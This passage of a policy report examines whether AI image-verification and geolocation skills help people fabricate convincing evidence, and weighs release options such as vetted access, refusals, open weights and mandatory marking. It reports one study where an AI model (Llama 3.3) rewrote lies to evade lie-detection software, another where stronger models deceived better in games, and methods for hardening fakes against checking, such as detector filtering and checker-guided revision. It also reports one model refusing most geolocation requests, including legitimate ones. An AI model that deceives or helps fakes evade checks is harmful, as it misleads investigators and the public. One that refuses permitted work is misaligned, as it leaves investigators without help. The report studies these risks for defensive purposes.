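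Real investigators overlook some errors. If they notice a wrong detail with probability d, the formula becomes:

chance that the fake passes = (1 − (1 − p) · d)¹⁰

With d = 0.5, the fake passes 60% of the time at p = 0.90 and 78% at p = 0.95, so the gain shrinks to 18 percentage points. Investigators could use the better model too. If it halves the faker's errors but doubles the share of errors that investigators notice, from 50% to 100%, the pass rate stays at 60%. The two effects may not cancel in practice, because a faker may have weeks to revise a picture that a newsroom may have only an hour to check.

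The assumption that the details are independent is doubtful. One mistake often causes several others. A generator that draws the wrong country's streets may get the signs, the kerbs and the road markings wrong together. At the other extreme, errors could be spread so that no fake ever has more than one. The average accuracy is the same in each row of this table, and investigators notice every error:

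| How the errors are related | Pass rate when each detail is right 90% of the time | Pass rate at 95% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| They are independent | 35% | 60% | 25 points |
| They never occur together | 0% | 50% | 50 points |

Most real cases probably fall between the top two rows, so the 35% and 60% figures likely understate how many fakes pass and overstate how much a checker adds. Outside records reduce the gain further. If investigators can find a contradicting satellite image or witness for half of all fakes, however good the pictures are, every figure in the table halves.

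### Grover, a generator that caught its own output

The idea that the two skills go together has a well-known precedent in text. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) described Grover, a model that could write a fake news article to fit a given headline, date and website. Paid raters scored propaganda articles for trustworthiness on a scale up to 3. Articles by human propagandists averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewrites averaged 2.42.

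Grover was also the best detector of its own articles. A version trained to separate them from human-written news was 92% accurate, compared with 73% for the best detector built on another model. Accuracy also depended on the relative size of the detector and the generator. It was about 90% when they were equally large, below 81% when the generator was larger, and above 98% when the generator was smaller.

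The likely explanation is that Grover's text lacks the unlikely words that people occasionally use. To keep the text coherent, Grover sampled each word only from a shortlist of the most probable options, which together covered, for example, 96% of the probability. If Grover's probabilities match human writing, a person's text of n words stays within the shortlist with probability 0.96ⁿ, which is under 2% for 100 words. A detector built from Grover has nearly the same shortlist, so it can detect when the unlikely words are missing.

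A detector can spot this statistical trace without knowing whether the story is true. Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors rely mainly on "distributional features rather than evidence". The closest visual equivalent is Pandey's test, in which a generator's own decoder was very good at recognising pictures the generator had made. Neither result covers the kind of verification an investigator does when comparing a building with a map.

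Grover shows that the ability to generate can help with detection, which is the reverse of the claim. A model also does not automatically recognise its own company's output. Grover's detector had trained on 5,000 labelled fakes, whereas GPT-5.4, used as an ordinary chatbot, missed most of the false documents made with OpenAI's own generator.

### Training one model to interpret and generate pictures

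More recent experiments test the claim in the right direction, by training a model to interpret pictures and then evaluating the pictures it makes. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers from Meta and the University of Oxford kept the amount of image-generation training fixed and varied the amount of training on interpreting images. The more interpretation training they added, the better the model's pictures matched the requests. Adding generation training did not clearly improve interpretation.

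A second experiment in the same paper tested what kind of knowledge carries over, using computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. The researchers removed one concept at a time, such as "yellow" or "four or more objects", from the generation training, but the model still encountered it in captions and questions about pictures. The model could then draw the missing spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects better than a model that had never encountered them, but it did no better with colours and shapes.

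A convincing street scene requires knowledge of both spatial relations, such as a mosque standing to the left of a bridge, and details that are mostly colour and shape, such as the look of a particular kerb or shop sign. The experiment therefore suggests that only some of the knowledge a model uses to check images would carry over to the images it makes. However, the experiment used blocks and spheres rather than real streets like those in Tehran, and the scoring model checked only whether the requested feature was there.

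Other work broadly agrees but shows that the model's design matters. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) reviews several controlled studies and concludes that training on interpretation helps generation, while training on generation helps interpretation only inconsistently. Yet *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that training a model on both tasks made its pictures worse when it used the same internal parts for everything, and improved them only when text and images had separate parts. So better interpretation does not guarantee better generation, even within one model.

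Unlike these experiments, *UniGenDet* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model specifically to catch fakes as well as to generate images, starting from BAGEL. Training on both tasks greatly improved the model's ability to recognise generated images. It also made the model's own images more like real ones. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard statistical measure of the difference between generated and real images, fell from 22.9 to 17.5.

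This is the most direct published support for the claim, but it has two weaknesses. First, the improved model had extra training on attractive web pictures, and the test compared its output with pictures from the same large collection. No model in the comparison had the extra pictures without the detection training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning to detect fakes. Second, the measure compares thousands of pictures at once, so it can show that the textures and lighting are more natural on average, but not that an investigator would accept any one picture as evidence.

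### What generators know about real places

A model that can identify a street from a photograph may not be able to draw it. In *GeoFidelity-Bench*, Tan (2026) had six image generators draw 112 named stretches of street in 25 cities. Software then compared each picture with real photographs of the requested street and of up to four others, usually including two in the same city.

The generated pictures most resembled the right street 40% of the time. Real photographs that Tan had set aside matched it 86% of the time, and real photographs of other streets in the same country matched it 26% of the time. The generators had learned something about the places, but mostly about the city rather than the street. Giving them a wrong street name in the same city lowered the match rate by only 2.5 points. The pictures often had the right kind of vegetation or density of signs but the wrong kerbs, lane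 markings, shopfronts and poles, which are the details an investigator would compare.

The six generators are open models, some of them several years old, so commercial ones may be more accurate. Tan also did not test whether a picture showed a street as it was on a particular date. A generator might otherwise reproduce a street perfectly but include a shop that had closed, or leave out scaffolding that was up that week. No published test of generators seems to cover this, and the dating tests on vision-language models suggest that the checkers would often miss such errors.

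People who make fakes can avoid most of these problems by starting from a real picture. The Google Earth image generator worked this way. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists used it to put a false Russian missile silo beside a real one, and challenged readers to tell them apart. The satellite image already contained the roads, fields and real silo, so the tool needed no prior knowledge of the site's appearance. For fakes of this kind, the starting picture supplies the most useful local knowledge, so a model's skill at verification adds less.

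### Letting a checker correct drafts

In *LEDGE*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of a better checker. They kept the pictures and the image editor the same and changed only the source of the corrections. The task was to make pictures match simple requests about the number, colour and position of objects. Their checker was a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which they tested before and after training it to diagnose errors. For comparison, they also gave the editor correct instructions for every failed picture, derived from the scoring software's list of errors.

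The table gives the share of pictures that matched the request, averaged over six kinds of task, for an old generator and a stronger one:

| Source of the corrections | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 42.2% | 72.0% |
| Checker before training | 50.9% | 74.1% |
| Checker after training | 59.4% | 76.0% |
| Correct instructions for every failure | 64.3% | 81.2% |

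With everything else the same, a better checker produced better pictures. The gain from training the checker was 8.5 points on the old generator but only 1.9 on the stronger one, perhaps partly because the checker had trained on the old generator's pictures. Carrying out the edits was a larger obstacle. Even with correct instructions, the editor failed to repair 61% of the old generator's failures and 68% of the stronger one's. In more than half of the old generator's unrepaired pictures, an object the instructions had asked for was still missing. In about one in ten, the edit had broken something that was right before.

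The scores probably exaggerate the benefit, because the checker learned from the same software that graded the results. Agarwal and colleagues had a person judge samples of the repaired pictures without knowing which method had produced them. Adjusting for the repairs this person rejected reduced the trained checker's advantage on the old generator from 9.0 points, counted over all pictures, to 3.4. Similarly, a fake corrected until it passes one model's checks may still not convince an investigator.

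Commercial generators benefit from a checker too. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026) describes a vision-language model that criticises successive drafts from generators including Google's Nano Banana. This worked better than generating many pictures in parallel, so extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement.

In both studies, success meant that the picture contained what the user had asked for. A request for a burning refinery can produce a picture that has every requested object but shows flames 4 km tall. The checker would need skills such as judging scale and reading shadows to catch that error, and earlier tests found models uneven at these. The results make it plausible that a checker would remove obvious contradictions from a fake, but they provide little evidence about whether it would remove the rarer errors that experts find by measurement.

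### Models that produce and detect lies

Research on written lies gives some reason to doubt that skill at verification and skill at fabrication improve together. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and the language model Llama 3.3 to rewrite statements so that lie-detection software would change its verdict. The model succeeded with 90.6% of the lies it tried to make look true, but with only 4.2% of the true statements it tried to make look false. People succeeded about half the time at both tasks. The model was evidently very good at making lies look honest, despite having little ability to identify what makes a statement look dishonest.

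Detection has lagged in other tests as well. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), models did little better than chance at telling whether writers believed what they were arguing, and language models tended to judge most texts sincere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites earlier research in which stronger models deceived more effectively in text-based games. If models can become better liars without becoming good at spotting lies, withholding verification skill would not stop them from improving at deception.

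These findings apply only loosely to pictures. A writer can leave out any detail that might be checked, but someone faking a photograph of a street has to show shadows, signs, parked cars and a skyline. Knowing what an investigator could check may therefore matter more for a false picture than for a false statement. The lie-detection software also analyzed only the wording and could not look for other evidence.

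### An experiment that would settle it

The claim concerns uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with a tool than with what they had before. Researchers could measure it by having two groups make fakes with the same generator and starting pictures, giving only one group feedback from a checking model. Experienced investigators would then judge the fakes without knowing which group made them.

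The group without the checker should still get the same number of revisions. Otherwise, the checker might get credit for improvements that any second attempt would have brought. In the test by Agarwal and colleagues, a fixed instruction to the editor to make the picture match the request did almost as well as the untrained checker (49.9% against 50.9%). A third group with a weaker checker would also help, because the claim is that *more* skill produces better fakes, not merely that feedback does.

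The investigators should see real photographs mixed in with the fakes, because otherwise they could expose every fake by rejecting everything. A verdict should count as an exposure only if the investigator names a genuine fault in the picture or a record that contradicts it, since a lucky guess is not evidence of the fake's quality. Investigators could give one verdict from the picture alone and a second after consulting maps, satellite archives and news reports. If the checker's advantage disappeared at the second stage, most of the protection would be coming from outside records.

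The experiment would create convincing fakes, so the events they show should be invented and harmless, and the pictures should stay offline. The pictures should keep their watermarks in case any leak, and the investigators would have to agree not to look for the watermarks.

Suppose that investigators expose 60% of the fakes made without the checker and 45% of those made with it. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of fakes needed in each group is:

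n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

The first bracket comes from the significance level and the 80% target. The second measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference. With 170 fakes per group, the margin of error on a 15-point difference would be about 10 points either way. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 60% versus 55%, would take about 1,530 fakes per group, so a result of "no significant difference" with 170 per group would not rule out a five-point effect.

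The formula also assumes that the fakes are independent. If each participant makes ten, a skilled participant's fakes will tend to succeed together. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between fakes by the same person, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 250 per group. The same problem arises if a few investigators judge all the pictures, so it is better to recruit many participants and investigators than to ask a few for more work.

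Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed OSINT research and found that no paper presenting an OSINT system had tested how its abilities might be misused. The nearest substitute is the work by Agarwal and colleagues, but it used no real places, attempts to deceive or expert investigators.

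## Deciding how to release and restrict these capabilities

Developers and governments have to decide who gets access to these models before anyone has measured how much a better detector helps people make fakes. They can still roughly estimate the likely gains and losses and identify which assumptions would change the decision.

### Weighing the two uses

A release decision starts with identifying who would use the model to check images and who might use it to deceive. The first group includes journalists, fact-checkers, human rights investigators and members of the public who ask a chatbot. Those who spread fakes in 2026 included a state-aligned newspaper, an embassy and imposter OSINT accounts. The resources of the second group matter because a government with its own image specialists may gain little from a public model, while someone running an imposter account alone may gain a lot.

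The next step is to estimate how much these capabilities would help each group beyond the tools it already has, including reverse image search, ordinary editing software and models that anyone can download. The step after that is to estimate how much harm each additional correct verdict prevents and each additional successful fake causes. A developer or regulator can then compare restrictions by how much each would hinder investigators and how much it would hinder fakers.

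Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. Investigators check 10,000 pictures a month, and a new model raises their share of correct verdicts from 60% to 75%, a gain of 1,500. Fakers make 500 serious fakes a month, and the share that survives checking rises from 35% to 45%, a cost of 50. If B is the harm that one extra correct verdict prevents and H is the harm that one extra surviving fake does, then:

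net benefit = 1,500 × B − 50 × H

Release is a net harm only if H is more than 30 times B.

A ratio of 30 can overstate the case for release, because most verdicts concern pictures that would have done little damage. Suppose only 15 of the 1,500 extra correct verdicts settle a serious dispute, and 5 of the 50 extra surviving fakes mislead people about a massacre or an attack. Counting only those cases, release does net harm if one such fake does more than 3 times the harm that one such verdict prevents. Sorting cases by seriousness is therefore better than relying on an average.

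The rise in survival is the least certain number. If skill at verifying pictures does not help at all in making fakes, the model adds no surviving fakes. If survival rose from 35% to 60%, 125 more fakes would survive and the break-even ratio would fall from 30 to 12. The gain for investigators is also uncertain. Any test of survival should let investigators use the new model too, and if the fakes are among the 10,000 checked pictures, each should be counted only once.

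### Risk compared with what already exists

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. They apply the steps to open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, but the same steps suit other releases. Applied to fabricated evidence, they look like this:

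| Step | What it involves for fabricated evidence |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Say who would make the fake, with what resources, and whom it would mislead |
| Describe the existing risk | Count recycled pictures, manual editing and generators already in use |
| Describe the existing defences | Include image search, satellite archives, marks and witnesses |
| Find evidence of added risk | Compare fakes made with and without the new model |
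| Judge how easily defences could improve | Consider whether investigators could use the same model |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Say how far the answer depends on the untested transfer of skill |

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. In the first of their own two worked examples, they judged that open models add little risk in finding software vulnerabilities, because defenders can use the same tools. In the second, sexual images made without the subject's consent, they judged the added risk considerable, because people could adapt open models to depict a specific person and had already done so. Fabricated evidence partly resembles both cases, since investigators can use the models too but can't recall a generator already on people's computers.

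The steps measure risk but do not determine whether to accept it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not provide a way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover unforeseen dangers. Deciding whether to accept the risk therefore also requires estimates of B and H.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose five releases each raise the survival rate of fakes by 2 percentage points. In the invented example, each release adds only 10 surviving fakes a month, so each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they raise the survival rate from 35% to 45%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends first setting a level of risk that society will tolerate, then comparing each marginal increase with that limit.

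Developers also argue that a rival will soon release something similar. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recommends that researchers set this argument aside and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This approach is compatible with assessing marginal risk if the baseline includes tools people can use today but excludes those a competitor might release next year.

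### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The balance of offence and defence is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe an attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. One of their measures is:

ratio for success = D / (smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success)

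A higher ratio means an easier attack. Suppose investigators spend 100 hours a month on checking, and a faker needs 10 hours to give a picture a 45% chance of surviving. The ratio is 100 divided by 10, or 10. If the investigators then spend 200 hours and the faker needs 40 for the same chance, the ratio falls to 5 and the balance shifts towards defence. If the faker needs only 16 hours, the ratio rises to 12.5 and the balance shifts towards offence.

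Garfinkel and Dafoe focused on what happens when both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a half-built border wall is of limited use because the attacker can go through the gap, so doubling its length to close the gap can much more than double its value.

The same pattern appears in a simple calculation. Suppose a faker finds a gap in the available evidence, such as a town with no recent satellite images, with probability p. Investigators independently close that gap with the same probability, perhaps by obtaining an image from another supplier. The faker then succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is 16% when p is 20%, 25% when p is 50%, 16% again at 80%, and about 5% at 95%. If better tools raise p equally for both sides, they help fakers until p reaches 50% and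 hurt them after that.

Investigators are probably not close to that point. Satellite companies delayed or blocked images during the Iran war, which left gaps that even a more capable model could not fill. Fakers also don't need to fool investigators if their audience believes the picture before anyone checks it.

Shevlane and Dafoe applied the idea to publishing AI research. How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they can use it. The people who gain most have enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to discover it themselves. The benefit to defenders depends on whether a good fix exists and how easily it can spread. A software company can often send users a fix within weeks. But a software update can't change people's habit of believing photographs, and warning them about fakes may make them distrust real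 pictures too.

A detector can also help people who make fakes. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when researchers used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise among those written by Grover, a fake-news generator, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. A faker could filter pictures the same way, which is an argument against giving everyone unlimited use of a good detector. Grover's makers published the generator anyway, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat.

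Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered security alone, without the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion is only one input to a decision.

Later work focuses less on which side is ahead and more on what would help defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that naming the favoured side is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push the balance towards defence either way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends spreading technology widely if it favours defence, and restricting it if it favours offence and could cause a catastrophe. This rule doesn't cover technology that favours offence but is not catastrophic, which may well describe a tool for making false pictures.

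A release that helps investigators overall could still leave some of them worse off. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers poorly resourced organisations facing attackers who have help from AI. A small newsroom in the same position may be unable to pay for satellite images or spare anyone to learn a new tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that developing AI for defence may speed up offence, sometimes unpredictably.

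### The people in the photographs

Geolocation can harm people even when nobody makes a fake. A model that can find the street in a news photograph may also find the street where a private person took a selfie. That person gains nothing from the lookup and usually never learns of it.

The 2025 paper *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* tested 25 models on photographs resembling social media posts. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, located 61% of them to within 1 km. On a more varied set of street-level scenes, it located only 11.6% to within 100 km. About 85% of the social-media-like photographs contained text, so 61% is probably too high an estimate for a selfie with no signs in view.

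The researchers name stalking, surveillance and targeting as predictable dangers, and they worry about autocratic governments, among other users. They also expect some companies to extract locations from photographs for advertising. The paper measures what the models can do but doesn't measure how often people use them this way, so the number of victims is unknown.

This harm needs to be counted separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people make 200 attempts a month to locate someone who doesn't want them to, and the model raises their success rate from 10% to 25%. That exposes 30 more people a month. If each exposure does 20 times the harm that one correct verdict prevents, the 30 exposures cancel out the benefit of 600 of the 1,500 extra verdicts. The break-even ratio for surviving fakes then falls from 30 to 18.

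Finer privacy controls could reduce this harm without ending all geolocation. Mendes and colleagues (2024), whose work supplied the social-media-like photographs, studied granular privacy control, which limits how precisely a model reveals a location, for example by letting it name the city but not the building. A stalker often knows the victim's city already, so withholding the street removes most of what the model could add.

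An investigator would lose less if the model named only the city, because that is enough to reject a caption that puts a picture in the wrong country, and investigators have to confirm the exact camera position on a map anyway. But a city-level answer would not distinguish between two streets in Tehran, and finding the right one by hand could take hours. A developer could allow precise answers for scenes of public events and coarser ones for pictures of homes or identifiable private people. The model would sometimes misclassify pictures, particularly those of homes hit by missiles.

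### Refusing requests

The best argument for refusing location requests is that exposure can be dangerous and irreversible, as when a stalker learns someone's address. A developer that refuses everyone also doesn't have to judge anybody's motives. The study that tested the 25 models comes closest to this position. It calls for ethical safeguards and better protection for users, but does not propose a complete ban.

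Refusals were also inconsistent across the models they tested. OpenAI's o4-mini failed to give a usable answer 61.4% of the time, largely because it refused, while GPT-4.1, from the same company, had a failure rate of 0.0%. Refusals protect people only if the alternatives also refuse, and anyone o4-mini refused could have used the more accurate GPT-4.1 instead. An investigator who used only o4-mini would have lost most of the help.

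Developers' written rules mostly depend on the user's purpose. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including monitoring or profiling them without authorisation. They also forbid deceit, impersonation, election interference, and using someone's realistic likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. No clause mentions working out where a photograph was taken.

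Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about location. It prohibits tracking people's physical location without their consent, and locating people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Journalism is exempt from that section unless it serves those purposes. Another section prohibits creating or spreading deceptive information about events, which would cover a false picture of an airstrike. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to such terms.

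Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It also bans passing off generated content as solely human work in order to deceive. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. Google explains in a help page that it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations.

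These rules are reasonable, but they are hard to enforce on a single request. "Where was this taken?" looks the same whether a fact-checker or a stalker asks it. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same difficulty with software vulnerabilities, where a company can see every request but still has to work out which ones are malicious. The rules are probably more useful for justifying the closure of an account after a pattern emerges than for stopping the first search.

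### Vetted access for investigators

Vetted access means giving approved users abilities that the public does not get. Its strongest advocates are in cybersecurity. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes differential access that favours defenders, because many capabilities help both attackers and defenders. Software that tests a network for weaknesses, for example, can help someone repair the network or break into it. For photographs, a developer might let everyone use a model to identify the city where a picture was taken, but let only approved investigators use it to identify the street.

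In the invented example, vetting users loses some correct verdicts because many people who check pictures would not qualify. Refusing everyone would lose many more and prevent only slightly more harm, since determined fakers and stalkers would use other models under either policy.

| Measure (all numbers invented) | Extra correct verdicts | Extra surviving fakes | Extra people located |
|---|---|---|---|
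| No restriction | 1,500 | 50 | 30 |
| Vetted access | 1,050 | 32 | 12 |
| Refusing everyone | 300 | 30 | 10 |

Compared with no restriction, vetting prevents 18 fakes and 18 exposures but loses 450 correct verdicts. At 20 verdicts each, preventing the exposures makes up for 360 of those verdicts. That leaves a loss of 90 verdicts to prevent 18 fakes, so vetting is worthwhile if a surviving fake does more than 5 times the harm that a correct verdict prevents. Moving from vetting to refusing everyone loses another 750 verdicts and prevents only two more fakes and two more exposures, so it is worthwhile only if a fake does more than 355 times the harm that a correct verdict prevents. Comparing a strict measure only with no restriction would hide how little it adds to a milder one.

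The hard part is choosing whom to approve. A large newsroom can prove its identity, but a volunteer in a country at war may have good reasons to remain anonymous. The imposter MizarVision account shows that fakers would apply too. Letting an AI company decide which journalists deserve the better tool is also risky, especially if those journalists are investigating the company.

Developers already run schemes of this kind for other fields. Anthropic lists verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI grants exceptions to partners case by case, and gives work in national security, intelligence and law enforcement as its example. Neither company lists a programme for people who verify pictures in its policy. A journalist who needs precise locations therefore has to rely on the public product, without the exception that a police force can apply for.

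### Limits on pictures of real places

A developer can also restrict what its image generator will draw without restricting verification. The main advantage is that investigators keep all the capabilities they use to check images. The developer could block requests to add bomb damage, military equipment or disasters to an identifiable place, while still letting a city planner add a bike lane.

Google withdrew its Google Earth image generator after a day. Henk van Ess, who raised the alarm about it, argued for limiting such tools inside reference products. He told NPR that continued development would mean fakes "made inside the thing people use to check whether pictures are true". Evan Hill, a visual investigator at the Washington Post, publicly asked whether Google had tested the idea for abuse before launch.

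Such a limit hurts architects, teachers and planners who had honest uses for the tool, and a fair assessment should count their loss. That loss is probably modest if they can still make the same picture in a separate program. The protection is modest for the same reason, since a faker can save a satellite image and edit it elsewhere, as in the Qatar radar case. Keeping generators out of reference maps is sensible and has few drawbacks, but it would prevent few fakes by skilled people.

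### Open release

When a model is released openly, investigators can run it on their own computers, so they don't have to upload a photograph that might identify a witness. They can also keep using the same version for years. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes research hard to repeat. Bellingcat lost access to its best-scoring model this way.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the wider case for open-weight models. Outsiders can inspect them for flaws, adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, and use them to depend less on a few powerful firms. The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the document openly discusses the drawbacks.

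The greatest drawback of an open release is that the developer cannot take the model back, see who uses it, or stop users from removing its safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend more cautious limits before an open release than before a closed one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also notes that open releases are irreversible and adds that open models have nearly caught up with closed ones.

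For geolocation, the gap between open-weight and closed models does seem to have narrowed. In the assessment of 25 models, the best open-weight model placed 36% of the social-media-like pictures within 1 km, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. In Anthropic's September 2026 test on Flickr photographs, the open-weight Kimi K3 placed 16.7% within 1 km, and the best closed model placed 23.7%. The tests used different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that refusing requests on a closed model now hinders a stalker less than it did in 2025.

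Image generators are already freely available. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many could run on a phone or laptop, and concluded that preventing their spread was generally not feasible. One more open generator therefore adds little risk if it is no better than those already available. A model that can check its own drafts against maps and shadows could add more, if no open model can yet do that well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the extra risk of open models over closed ones as still unclear. Developers can release a model's weights later but can't recall them, so it makes sense to test a self-checking model with investigators first.

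### What safety frameworks cover

A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Tse and colleagues' framework includes thresholds for large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Fabricated evidence could fall under manipulation. The framework also lists unlabelled AI content among the misuse risks of open models, partly because it makes fact-checkers' work harder.

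These categories are too broad to answer the question of transfer. A test of persuasion might measure whether a model's messages change people's minds, but not whether satellite images would expose its picture of a burning refinery as fake. Geolocation does not always fit one category. Anthropic measured it in September as part of a study of military targeting, which is a different danger from a stalker finding a former partner's street.

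Before a release, a regulator could ask the developer to report how often the model locates ordinary people's photographs to within a street, and how many more fakes pass expert checks when the faker has the model's help. The first is easy to measure with existing methods, but the second requires a controlled experiment.

### Mandatory marking and the EU's AI Act

Marking generated images doesn't restrict the people who check pictures, and it also helps expose fakes that would have survived without the new model. In the invented example, 225 of the 500 fakes survive after release. If 40% of those came from generators that had to add a mark, and investigators looked for the mark in half of those cases, they would expose another 45. That would nearly offset the 50 surviving fakes that the release added, without losing any correct verdicts.

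Full Fact (2026) recommends that the UK require large platforms, search engines and AI systems to label AI-generated content consistently and in a form that works across companies, so that investigators would no longer need each company's own checker. In its YouGov poll, 66% of UK adults said the government was doing too little about AI-generated misinformation, and 9% said it was doing the right amount. The poll shows general support for more government action, but it doesn't show whether people support labelling.

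The European Union already has such a law in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, explains that providers must mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as AI-generated or manipulated. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, people and organisations that use AI to create deepfakes must separately disclose that they have done so.

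Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* explains that the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in June, gave systems on the market before 2 August extra time, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the marking duty. That deadline has now passed. The package also bans "nudifier" apps from December. This ban targets products built for one harmful purpose and does not restrict general image generators.

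According to Cobalt, the marking duty does not require anyone to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, although the European Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible. Most fakes from the first months of the Iran war could therefore reappear without a mark. Marking rules also don't cover real photographs with false captions.

Downloadable models are a more lasting problem. Tse and colleagues explain that users can run them without any marking software, or alter a model to remove marking built into its weights. The law can require the company that releases a model to include marking, but it can't force a faker to keep it. If most honest users' pictures carry marks and most of the serious fakes don't, people may start to treat unmarked pictures as genuine.

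It is too early to measure the law's effect. Counting marks among exposed fakes would be misleading, because marked fakes are easier to expose. Regulators would learn more by making harmless test pictures with every generator sold in the EU, sharing them through social media and messaging apps, and recording how many still carry a mark that an independent investigator can read.
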